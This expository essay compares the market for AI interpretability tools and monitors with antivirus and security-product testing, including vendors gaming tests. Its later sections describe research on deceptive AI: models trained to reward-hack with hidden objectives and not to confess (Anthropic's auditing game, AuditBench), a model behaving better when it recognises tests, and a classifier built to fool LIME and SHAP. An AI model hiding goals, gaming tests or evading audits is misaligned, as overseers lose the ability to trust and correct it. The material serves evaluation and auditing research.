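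A benchmark can also lose its neutrality through marketing. OWASP, a nonprofit that promotes software security, hosts a collection of Java test programs called the OWASP Benchmark. In January 2016, OWASP said its board was not comfortable with how an unnamed vendor's tool had been promoted using this "early stage and technically limited project" (OWASP, 2016). The board had met the project's leaders and the vendor's representatives in October 2015, then moved the project back to the lowest stage of its review process in December. To advance again, the project needed several community supporters and independence from any vendor.

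OWASP objected to who was behind the test and how the vendor had used OWASP's name. It didn't say the vendor's scores were false, and it still thought the benchmark was worth developing. Publishing detailed results makes such scores easier to check. For example, ZAP, a security scanner, passes 224 of the benchmark's 251 tests for one kind of attack, and its website lists each test, including those it fails.

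Some of the best evidence that static analysis works comes from everyday use. Coverity began scanning open-source software in 2006 with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. Maxwell, presenting the project, reported that it had grown from 35 programs to more than 300, with over 15,000 bugs fixed. Those fixes are far more persuasive evidence that the tool finds real bugs than a benchmark score would be, but they don't show how many bugs it missed or whether another tool would have found more.

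### How far the comparison goes

Interpretability monitors closely resemble static analysis tools. Both miss problems and raise false alarms, both can do well on artificial tests but badly on real data, and customers can try both on their own material. Buyers of monitors can therefore apply most of what buyers of static analysis tools have learned.

The comparison is weaker for explanations. A bug warning points to a place in the code, and a programmer can often confirm it with an input that makes the program fail there. Delaitre and colleagues had such inputs for almost all of their Wireshark faults. If a vendor says a model refuses a request because it has recognised a threat, there is no line of code to read, and steering the model may not rule out other explanations.

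Even a warning that people could check didn't always convince them. When Coverity's tool caught one team's code writing past the end of a block of memory, the programmer insisted that the language standard allowed it. After a heated argument he proposed that they agree to disagree, though anyone could have looked up the standard and seen that he was wrong. Interpretability vendors have no such standard to show a customer who doubts a correct explanation, and they have less reason to worry that a customer will discover that an explanation is wrong.

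Software faults that every tool misses also tend to surface eventually. Wireshark's users ran into many of them, and NIST later drew its 49 known answers from their reports. AI incident reports usually record what a model did but seldom establish what inside the model caused it. A vendor's wrong explanation could therefore go undetected for years.

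## What happened with security products and their testing laboratories

Buyers of security products have even less evidence of whether a product works than buyers of static analysis tools do. If a company installs a new product and no attacker gets in, the product may have worked, or perhaps no attacker tried very hard.

Suppose attackers would normally break into a company in one year out of ten, and a product would halve that risk if it worked. The company thinks there is an even chance that it does. After three years without a break-in, that chance has risen to

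(0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.54

The company has learned very little from three years without a break-in. It would have learned more from a break-in during the first year, but there would still have been a one in three chance that the product worked.

Testing laboratories get evidence about security products faster by attacking them on purpose. Good results help sell products, so vendors have fought with the laboratories, and with each other, over which version to test, whose malware to use and who may publish the results.

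### What buyers say about the market

The cryptographer Schneier (2007) argued in *A Security Market for Lemons* that computer security had many of the characteristics of Akerlof's used-car market. His example was Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that the stick had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could easily bypass the password, and that the data wasn't encrypted. Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick on his desk was any better.

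Schneier also recalled that more than a hundred firewalls had competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In his account, buyers couldn't compare security, so the products that won were easy to set up and didn't annoy people. Reviewers measured what they could, such as how many packets of data a firewall handled per second. He gave no figures on how secure the losing firewalls were, so this part of his case rests on his experience. Secustick seems to have left the market after the exposure, which suggests that expert testing works well on a simple product. A firewall is much harder to test, and its vendor may have released a new version by the time the tester finishes.

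Schneier mentioned warranties as one way for a good vendor to stand out. *Cyber warranties*, by Woods and Moore, later analysed 15 of them and concluded that they moved little risk from customer to vendor. The warranties did force vendors to disclose their products' limitations, so customers could learn something from the exclusions.

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), written by the consultant Joseph Hubback, tested the lemons theory by interviewing more than 100 people in the market. About half were heads of security at large companies and government bodies, and the rest included vendors, assessors and regulators. Ninety per cent said the technology was less effective than it needed to be, and about two thirds proposed independent assessment as the remedy. Nobody could point to a common definition of effectiveness, and almost everyone needed a couple of minutes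 to think of an answer when asked for one.

More than half of the security chiefs said, without prompting, that they relied on advice from peers. Only 35% brought up certificates or standards, and about 20% mentioned penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. One technology chief estimated that 1% of organisations test a product thoroughly before buying it, and several other interviewees broadly agreed. If so, most peer advice comes from people who haven't thoroughly tested the product either. A banking security chief remarked that "regulators will be satisfied if you buy the industry standard products", which is close to what Grigg predicted about buyers who want to avoid blame.

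These are opinions from people whom Hubback chose for their expertise, and they don't measure how well any product works. After his open questions, he presented the economic explanation to interviewees, and everyone who saw a problem with the technology agreed with that explanation. People often agree with a plausible theory when an interviewer offers one. The report discloses that Garrison, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time. He kept editorial control, but Garrison sells to high-security government agencies, and the report advises private companies to move towards those agencies' stricter standards.

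### Antivirus products tuned to the test

In 2015 three leading laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, stripped the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of that year's certificates. Qihoo's antivirus product contained four detection engines. In every copy Qihoo submitted for testing, an engine from the Romanian firm Bitdefender was on and Qihoo's own engine was off. According to the laboratories' joint statement (quoted in Cluley, *Revealed*), users in Qihoo's main markets apparently got copies with Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off. The laboratories' data suggested that those users had considerably weaker protection and more false alarms.

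Qihoo denied any manipulation and said it had declared the configuration. It said it gave the public its own engine because most of its users had devices with little computing power. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo then left the tests, calling the laboratories' standards outdated. Qihoo may have had a good reason to ship a lighter engine, but customers needed to know how well that engine protected them, and the laboratories had tested a different one.

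AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Products* shows how much the choice of engine mattered when the lab scored two set-ups of the same Qihoo product separately in October 2017. The product got 1 point out of 6 for protection and no certificate with its default engine, but 4 points and a certificate with engines from Bitdefender and Avira.

Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* explains that Qihoo supplied the 2015 software to the laboratories because it was not widely available outside China. Testers could avoid relying on a vendor's copies by getting the software the way ordinary customers do. Even that might not have been enough, because Qihoo had also put the Bitdefender version on parts of its websites that looked public, so testers would have needed the version that people in China were actually downloading.

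Tencent, another Chinese company, lost its 2015 certificates a week later for a different trick. AV-TEST also measures how much an antivirus product slows a computer down, and it noticed that Tencent's product had become much faster from one month to the next. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*) that the product was skipping exactly the programs AV-TEST used for the measurement. It recognised them by file name, such as "AcroRd32.exe" for Acrobat Reader. When AV-TEST renamed the files, the product slowed down again.

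Buying Tencent's software anonymously would not have exposed the cheating. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reports that the shortcuts were in all recent public versions. They put customers at risk, because the shortcuts relied on a list of names and an attacker could give malware one of those names. The list changed whenever the laboratory changed its programs. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin thought Tencent could keep it up to date because every copy of the software sent data back to the company.

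### Cylance and the choice of malware

Cylance, an American company, sold antivirus software that used machine learning to judge whether a file was malicious. Traditional products relied more on recognising known malware. Cylance argued that standard tests favoured the older method and encouraged customers to run their own tests with malware it supplied.

In November 2016 an engineer at one prospective customer tried 48 of Cylance's samples. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and its competitors flagged fewer. The engineer became suspicious of nine of the files, and further checks found malware in only two of those, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*. The other seven were harmless. A rival that caught all 41 real samples and correctly ignored the seven harmless files would have scored only

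41 / 48 ≈ 85%

on a test in which it had made no mistakes.

SecurityWeek put Cylance's false-positive rate at just over 14.5%, which is the share of its alarms that were false (7 of 48). Cylance flagged all seven harmless files, but seven broken files are weak evidence of how it would treat a customer's ordinary documents.

Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) says the company distributed the bad files "only by accident". It had used automatic tools to disguise known malware, as attackers do, and the tools sometimes broke the files. Cylance said it had since begun to check that each sample ran. The explanation is plausible, and the chief executive of the laboratory NSS Labs thought the approach was sound, though poorly executed. But even working samples would have favoured Cylance, because they began as malware that at least ten antivirus products already recognised, and Cylance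 then altered them to make them harder for products relying on recognition to detect. Real attackers do this too, but they also use malicious documents and the computer's own administrative tools, which the samples did not include.

Cylance was less willing to accept tests that it didn't control. Its rival Sophos filmed a comparison of the two companies' products and posted the video online. Sophos' *Thoughts on Comparative Testing* (2016) says Cylance then contacted the reseller that had provided its software, raised concerns about the licence and threatened "retribution" unless the video came down. Sophos removed it at the reseller's request. This is a competitor's account, but it shows how a vendor can use licence terms to put pressure on a customer's supplier as well as the customer.

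Independent laboratories can also run tests that suit one vendor. In February 2017, *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes* (Barker, 2017) reported an AV-TEST result in which Cylance scored more than 97% and five older rivals averaged 42%. In a statement reposted in *Vendors respond to Cylance's new testing methods with AV-TEST*, Sophos, one of the five, complained that AV-TEST had run a "marketing influenced" assessment that scanned files offline. Products that look up files over the internet do worse without a connection. A buyer whose machines often work offline might want that test, but the gap in scores would mislead most buyers.

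### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

NSS Labs sold test reports to buyers of security products and did private tests for vendors. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, then ended the arrangement because it thought the tests were poor. NSS Labs got a copy through a reseller and tested it for a public report anyway. CrowdStrike sued in February 2017 to stop publication, but a judge refused to block the report, and NSS Labs published it with a "caution" rating for Falcon.

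In September 2018 NSS Labs brought its own lawsuit, accusing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) of conspiring to boycott it. AMTSO is a nonprofit whose members include testing laboratories but are mostly vendors. NSS Labs objected to AMTSO's draft standard, which called for testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test. NSS Labs compared this to handing out the answers before an exam.

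NSS Labs lost ground on both fronts in 2019:

- In May it settled with CrowdStrike on confidential terms, withdrew the 2017 result and apologised. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes its admission that it had not properly configured Falcon "with prevention capabilities enabled".
- In August a federal court dismissed its claims against the others but let it try again. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by the law firm that represented AMTSO, explains that the standard was voluntary and that a vendor majority did not amount to coercion.
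- In October it filed an amended complaint, then dropped the case on 3 December, a day before its response to the defendants was due, according to Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019).

No court heard evidence on whether the vendors had organised a boycott. It is also hard to know how bad the Falcon test was, because NSS Labs made its admission as part of a settlement. If the admission is accurate, the case shows a drawback of buying a product without its vendor's knowledge. The tester gets the same software as everyone else but may set it up wrongly, and the vendor has no chance to point this out before publication.

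During the dispute, NSS Labs made a change that was bad for buyers by hiding the names of low-scoring vendors in its 2019 report on the same kind of product. Its chief executive called this a "promote, not demote" approach, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. He didn't attribute the change to the lawsuits, though a laboratory has less reason to fear a lawsuit if it names only the vendors that score well. NSS Labs closed in 2020.

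### Who pays for tests, and what AMTSO asks of them

One telecoms security chief told Debate Security that each detailed set of tests cost his company hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 100 customers each ran their own $200,000 test, they would spend $20 million in total. Sharing a single test would cost them $2,000 each.

Most of Hubback's interviewees thought vendors should pay for the shared test and recover the money through their prices. This spreads the cost fairly, but laboratories may then compete for vendors' business by being lenient. When buyers pay, the laboratory has no financial tie to the vendor, but different buyers may each pay for the same work. An industry association could pay instead if its members agreed on how to split the cost.

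Vendors often pay testing laboratories for certification, private testing or commissioned comparisons. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play" organisation, although it had once been a paying client itself. CrowdStrike's 2016 payment evidently did not secure it a good public rating.

AMTSO's standard tries to make tests comparable whoever pays. Its members adopted it by vote, and laboratories can choose whether to follow it. AMTSO (2025) checked a test by the Polish laboratory AVLab against the standard, criterion by criterion. Before testing, the laboratory has to write a plan that sets out, among other things:

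- the methodology, and the kind of environment that the test imitates
- how it will report the version of each product
- how it will score products and award any certificates
- how it will choose malware samples, and how it will confirm that they really are malware
- how vendors can dispute results, and whether they can opt out

The standard also has testers disclose how they funded the test, though it lets them charge vendors for taking part.

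Under these rules, confirming each sample would have removed Cylance's broken files, and a dispute process might have caught the wrong settings on Falcon. But a test can follow its plan exactly and still bear little resemblance to real attacks. And the same advance notice that lets an honest vendor correct a tester's mistake gives a less honest vendor time to prepare for the test.

### MITRE's tests and their many winners

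MITRE, an American nonprofit, instead published detailed results with no scores or ranking. Its ATT&CK Evaluations imitate the methods of a known group of attackers, step by step, and record how each product responds. In late 2019, for example, MITRE tested products from 21 vendors against the methods of APT29, a Russian hacking group. The group's methods were public, so vendors could prepare.

For each step, MITRE recorded whether the product missed it, logged raw data about it, raised a general alert or identified the exact technique. Suppose product A logs 98 of 100 steps but identifies the technique in only 60, while product B logs 92 and identifies 90. A's vendor can truthfully advertise the best visibility and B's the best detection, but neither claim covers how many false alarms the products would raise on an ordinary day.

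MITRE avoided controversy by not picking a winner in its ATT&CK Evaluations, but this left vendors to declare victory in their own marketing. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) warned readers about marketing spin, then declared that Cybereason had achieved the best results in the history of the evaluations, with "No spin or creative manipulation", and invited them to Cybereason's webinar. In 2025 several participants claimed to have detected 100% of the attacks, according to OffSeq's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. A buyer with specialist staff can still use the raw data to choose a product that suits its own needs, which would be harder with a single score.

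Participation has since fallen sharply. Chelmo's *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals* (2026) counts nearly 30 vendors in past rounds, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed in September that they were leaving too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) called Microsoft's decision especially surprising because the company had used earlier results to promote its product.

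Forrester thought some vendors had put their own product work first. Others may have expected to do badly. MITRE publishes every participant's results, so a vendor can avoid a bad published result only by not taking part. Buyers can't tell whether a vendor stayed out for this reason because, as in Dye's model of disclosure, some vendors have good reasons for staying out.

MITRE responded by promising more dialogue with vendors for the 2026 round. This could bring some vendors back, but it may also give them more say over the test. At least one company, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part. The 2025 results came out on 10 December, and there was no sign of the 2026 results by the start of this December.

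### Certificates that attracted the wrong websites

Certificates can mislead even when nobody cheats on a test. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then a nonprofit, which certified their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list with data on more than 500,000 popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for spyware and for spam sent to people who gave their email addresses. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of the others.

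Edelman's explanation was that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe didn't check them thoroughly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* reports that the pattern held among complex commercial sites alone, so it wasn't only due to simple, harmless sites not applying. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter rules and did better. Edelman (2006) also cited certifiers' financial incentive, since they earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. His data fit that explanation but can't separate the effect of fees from other causes. Experiments that change how auditors are paid provide better evidence.

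TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. This is compatible with Edelman's figures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and TRUSTe rejects 120 applicants, including 52 of the bad ones. The share of bad sites among those it certifies is

48 / 880 ≈ 5.5%

The process would have caught more than half of the bad applicants, but the seal would still be a warning sign because so many bad sites applied.

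TRUSTe's fairer objection was that its standards concerned privacy and informed choice, while SiteAdvisor tested for other kinds of harm. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Still, visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe in general. People could likewise take a statement that an interpretability vendor has examined a model to mean that the model is safe in general, and developers with the most to prove might be the keenest to buy such a statement.

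### Remedies that could carry over

Some of the laboratories' methods would be cheap to copy, while others depend on features that the interpretability market doesn't have.

| Method | What it guards against | How it could work for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through an ordinary account | A special version for testers, like Qihoo's | Possible for hosted tools, but not for custom research |
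| Changing details that shouldn't matter | Tuning to a known test, like Tencent's | Reword the prompts or change the formatting, then test again |
| Adding harmless cases | Products that flag too much, like Cylance's | Include unaltered models and ordinary sessions |
| Publishing the plan in advance | Moving the goalposts, and disputes over settings | State the baseline, threshold and scoring before the test |
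| Disclosing who paid | Hidden conflicts of interest | Name the payer, and anyone who supplied free access or computing |

Changing irrelevant details of a test has the best record, since it caught Tencent outright. It matters more when the vendor hosts the tool, because the vendor can then see every test a customer runs, much as Tencent could see what its software was scanning. Customers should therefore keep some test cases off the platform until the final round.

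False-alarm tests are now routine for antivirus products, but vendors still contest them. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) lists their usual objections, such as that a wrongly blocked program was too new or that no user had complained about it. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, because users may not realise that the blocked program was safe. Interpretability testers would find vendors' objections harder to answer. AV-Comparatives can establish that a program is harmless, but if an interpretability tool reports a hidden goal in an ordinary model, its vendor can say that the goal is real and nobody had noticed it before.

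Anonymous purchase works best when combined with a right of reply. A tester could buy access through an ordinary customer, run the test, then show the vendor the settings and give it a week to object before publication. The vendor couldn't prepare a special version for the test, and the tester would be less likely to repeat NSS Labs' mistake.

Disclosing who paid for a test is easy but helps readers the least, because they still have to guess how much the money affected the results. Money would probably have more influence on a laboratory that tested interpretability tools, because it would have only a few vendors as clients.

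## What an AI developer or business customer can check

Buyers of interpretability tools have to do most of the testing themselves because they have no laboratory tests to consult, not even flawed ones like those for antivirus software. How much they can test depends mainly on whether they have the model's weights.

### Checking a claim step by step

Suppose an insurer has adapted an open model to answer customers' questions, and some of the model's answers contain promises of payouts that the policy doesn't cover. A vendor says that a feature it labels "customer is upset" causes the problem and that turning the feature down fixes it.

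The insurer should start by writing down a definition of success that a test could show was not met, such as "halves the share of answers that contain a false promise, without making the other answers less useful." "Fixes the problem" is too vague. Two claims handlers could judge the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The test also needs enough conversations. If 8% of answers contain a false promise, halving that share would mean 8 false promises against 4 in a test of 100 conversations per version, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000 conversations per version, it would mean 80 against 40, which is very unlikely to be luck.

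The vendor should not have seen these conversations. Ideally they come from a later month than the ones it worked with, because it may have unintentionally tuned its fix to quirks of the earlier ones.

The insurer should then test the cheapest alternatives on the same conversations, such as adding one sentence to the model's instructions to forbid promises of payment. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind advise researchers to start with simple methods like prompting and probes, and to design new ones only if those fail. Their team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by how well they reproduced activations. The team later concluded that it would have learned far more by testing them on practical tasks.

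If the insurer also wants to know whether the vendor's explanation is right, it should repeat the analysis on a model with the same design but random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Someone who checks 1,000 features for a link with upset customers, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive on each, should expect about 50 false discoveries.

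A statistical correction removes most of those, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. A model with random weights still preserves some information about the words in a text, so a probe on it can pick up words like "furious". If a probe for upset customers is right 90% of the time on the trained model and 80% on the randomised one, most of its success doesn't depend on what the model learned. SAEs have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on language models of various sizes with SAEs trained on randomised versions of those models. In many settings, software that rates how well feature descriptions fit scored both similarly.

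The insurer, or a specialist it hires, then tests cause and effect by turning the feature down and counting the false promises, and repeats the test with a random direction of equal strength. If both reduce false promises equally, the vendor may only have damaged the model enough to make it say less. If neither has any effect, the vendor could still be right, because networks often contain redundant pathways, and another may take over when the first is blocked.

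The last step is a trial on the real task. The insurer could give half its customers the altered model for a month and compare the two groups on false promises, complaints and calls to the helpline. A model that avoids false promises by refusing to discuss payouts would make fewer of them but lead to more complaints and calls. An insurer that only wants fewer false promises can skip the randomised model and the random direction, since those mainly test the explanation.

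### Planted-behaviour tests

None of these steps shows whether a tool would find a problem that nobody knows about. To test this, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

The best-known test of this kind took place at Anthropic in 2025 and appears to be the one Amodei described in his essay. Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, regardless of what the user wanted.

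Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used SAE features, unusual prompts that drew out what the model knew, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, failed. The result was partly a success for interpretability, as it is often described, but the successful teams could also search documents that described the flaws. With only four teams, nobody can say how those three would have done with the weights alone.

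Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour they used two ways of planting it:

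- Transcripts show the model behaving in the unwanted way, and it learns to imitate them.
- Documents, such as fictional test reports, describe a model that behaves that way, and the model learns that it is the one described.

They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run it could chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

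| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied inputs | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied inputs | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with varied inputs | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the middle three rows, a second language model wrote many different inputs for the agent. Without those inputs, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

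The five white-box interpretability tools helped most on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

The SAEs in this test, which Goodfire had released for Llama, added little overall, but they did help the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with the SAE, which pointed it towards AI policy. With either of two tools that don't use activations, though, it found the bias in 15. In another case, the SAE turned up features about programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, and the agent didn't see what they meant, though a better investigator might have. Haiku 4.5 is well behind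 the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help with their tools.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A vendor whose tool finds nine out of ten planted behaviours has shown that the tool can find behaviours planted by the method used in that test. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They planted each quirk using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

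One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified these models' quirks 41.1% of the time. The researchers then trained clean models of a different design on the first models' answers. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. When the first model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, a common method in commercial training, the oracle identified the quirk in the new model 5.6% of the time.

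Quirks planted by the most realistic of the seven methods were among the hardest for the tools to find. The researchers worked these quirks into the data Ai2 had originally used to train the model, instead of adding them to a finished model. This suggests that faults that models pick up in ordinary training may be harder to find than most planted ones. However, the evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, and nobody knows which planting method best imitates a fault in a frontier model.

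A tool's failure to find planted behaviours is more informative than its success. A tool that misses a planted behaviour is unlikely to find subtler natural ones, though it might find stronger ones.

A buyer with weights can set its own test. It could prepare ten pairs of models, each with one clean copy and one that has a planted behaviour, and ask the vendor which is which. A vendor that guessed would get at least nine pairs right with probability

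(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

The buyer should plant the behaviours by several methods and ask what each one is. It should then repeat the exercise with single models, because comparing two copies is easier than examining one. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results when the tools had a second model for comparison.

### When more than one explanation fits

Even a buyer with full access may find that the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. For example, suppose a light has two switches and comes on when exactly one of them is up. One description of the rule is "at least one switch is up, but not both". Another is "the first is up and the second is down, or vice versa". The two descriptions always give the same answer but reach it by different steps, and inspecting the circuit may not show which steps it uses.

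Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to follow this rule and looked. It had two inner layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible sub-network. They found 85 parts of the network that could do the whole job alone. Each could be read as a chain of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of

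85 × 535.8 ≈ 45,500

explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also began from two candidate rules and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each rule predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both rules. Intervening on a network is usually the strongest test of an explanation, and here rival explanations passed it.

The problem grew with network size, and the typical number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000 as the inner layers went from two neurons to five. The problem shrank when a network had to learn several rules at once, which leaves less spare capacity. Large language models learn many things, but Méloux and colleagues can't say how common the problem is in them, because nobody could list all the explanations of such a model.

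For many customers, this doesn't matter. If the insurer doesn't know whether its model makes false promises because customers are upset or because their messages are long, it can write calm long messages and angry short ones and see which produce false promises. If two explanations imply the same behavior for every message a customer might send, the insurer can use either. The difference matters to someone who wants assurance about untested situations, such as what a model would do if it could escape its developer's control.

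Many older explanation products use attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a decision. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. A bank whose software offers three methods can pick the one that gives the most convenient answer, even without intending to deceive anyone.

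Attributions can also be deliberately manipulated. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided according to race, but two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, did not reveal this. Both methods alter a person's details and measure how the decision changes, and the altered records often look unlike those of any real person. The classifier detected such records and applied a harmless rule to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers have fooled other methods with small changes to an input that alter the attribution almost at will without changing the model's answer. A bank can protect itself from the first trick by comparing the decisions on pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race, or in something closely tied to it.

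### What each kind of buyer can do

| Check | Frontier developer | Company that adapts an open model | Customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data and cheap baselines | Yes | Yes | Only for the model's answers |
| Randomised model | Yes | With a specialist | No |
| Changing a component | Yes | With a specialist | No |
| Planted behaviours | Yes | With a specialist | No |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Yes | Only its own data, unless the rest is public | No |
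| Effect on the real task | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A frontier developer can run every check and often build the tool too. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its standard alignment tests found no misbehaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the activations that represented this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best method used a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. A developer that can do this in-house will mostly pay vendors to save its researchers' time. It still needs people who didn't build a tool to test it, since employees can be as attached to their own methods as any vendor.

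A company that adapts an open model has the weights but often lacks someone who knows how to analyze them. Ordinary engineers can carry out the steps that matter most to it, which are testing on fresh data, comparing against simple baselines and running a live trial. For the other steps, it could hire a specialist for a few weeks, preferably one with no connection to the vendor. It can also compare its model with the original, which makes it easier to find faults introduced by its own training, but not ones that were already there.

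A customer of a closed model can check almost nothing about its internals. If the developer says that a vendor examined the model and found no hidden goals, the customer can't repeat the examination or even confirm that it covered the version the customer uses. The customer may also be unable to use the techniques that worked best in *AuditBench*, because closed services often don't let customers write the first words of the model's answer or have the model continue raw text.

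A customer that uses a closed model can still buy a monitor that runs messages through a separate open model and reads that model's internals. Rakuten's filter works this way. The customer can test such a monitor thoroughly, but it would only provide information about the messages, not about the closed model's reasoning.

### What anyone can check when everything is public

Few developers publish their training data, so hardly anyone outside a developer can trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that produced it. Ai2 publishes its training data, along with intermediate versions of its Olmo models, the training recipes and the tests. Goodfire used these materials in research it published in June 2026, which Ai2 described in September.

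The data, a collection called Dolci, consists of about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran the pairs through a model not yet trained on them and used an SAE to record which features were more active in the preferred answers. If emoji features are more active there, for example, training should make the model use more emojis. The researchers then trained the model on the pairs and compared its answers before and after.

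The researchers' predictions about broad groups of features accounted for 90% of the variation in the real changes (an R² of 0.9). Their predictions about how the model would respond to one kind of prompt had an R² of only 0.58. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that also invites readers to sign up for Silico, reports only the 0.9, although three of its four case studies come from the less accurate kind of prediction. Both figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers drew the test prompts from Dolci itself and used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the outcome.

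The safety finding doesn't depend on the SAE. On standard tests, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with harmful requests more often after preference training. Goodfire traced part of this increase to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request framed as fiction and the rejected answer refused. The most consistent remedy was to reduce the reward for complying during training. Deleting the bad examples alone should bring a smaller improvement. In earlier work by Goodfire on an older Ai2 model, deleting the examples that a probe had flagged cut a similar behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels cut it by 78%.

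Narrower faults were harder to remove. The researchers tried to prevent four, including flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions and invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects. All four became less common on average, but the improvement was statistically clear only for the links. In another case, they deleted examples of an odd kind of fan fiction, but the model still became more willing to write it. They then found a larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training. They could find these only because Ai2 had published that data too.

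Bhalla and colleagues also tested a planted behaviour. They rewrote 5% of the training examples to mention goblins, and the model began to bring up goblins in about half its answers. Several remedies reduced this. For the remedies in the paper, the researchers worked out the goblin direction from examples they had written for the purpose, so they already knew what they were looking for. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can fix a fault than that it can find one, although Goodfire's post presents the test as proof of both.

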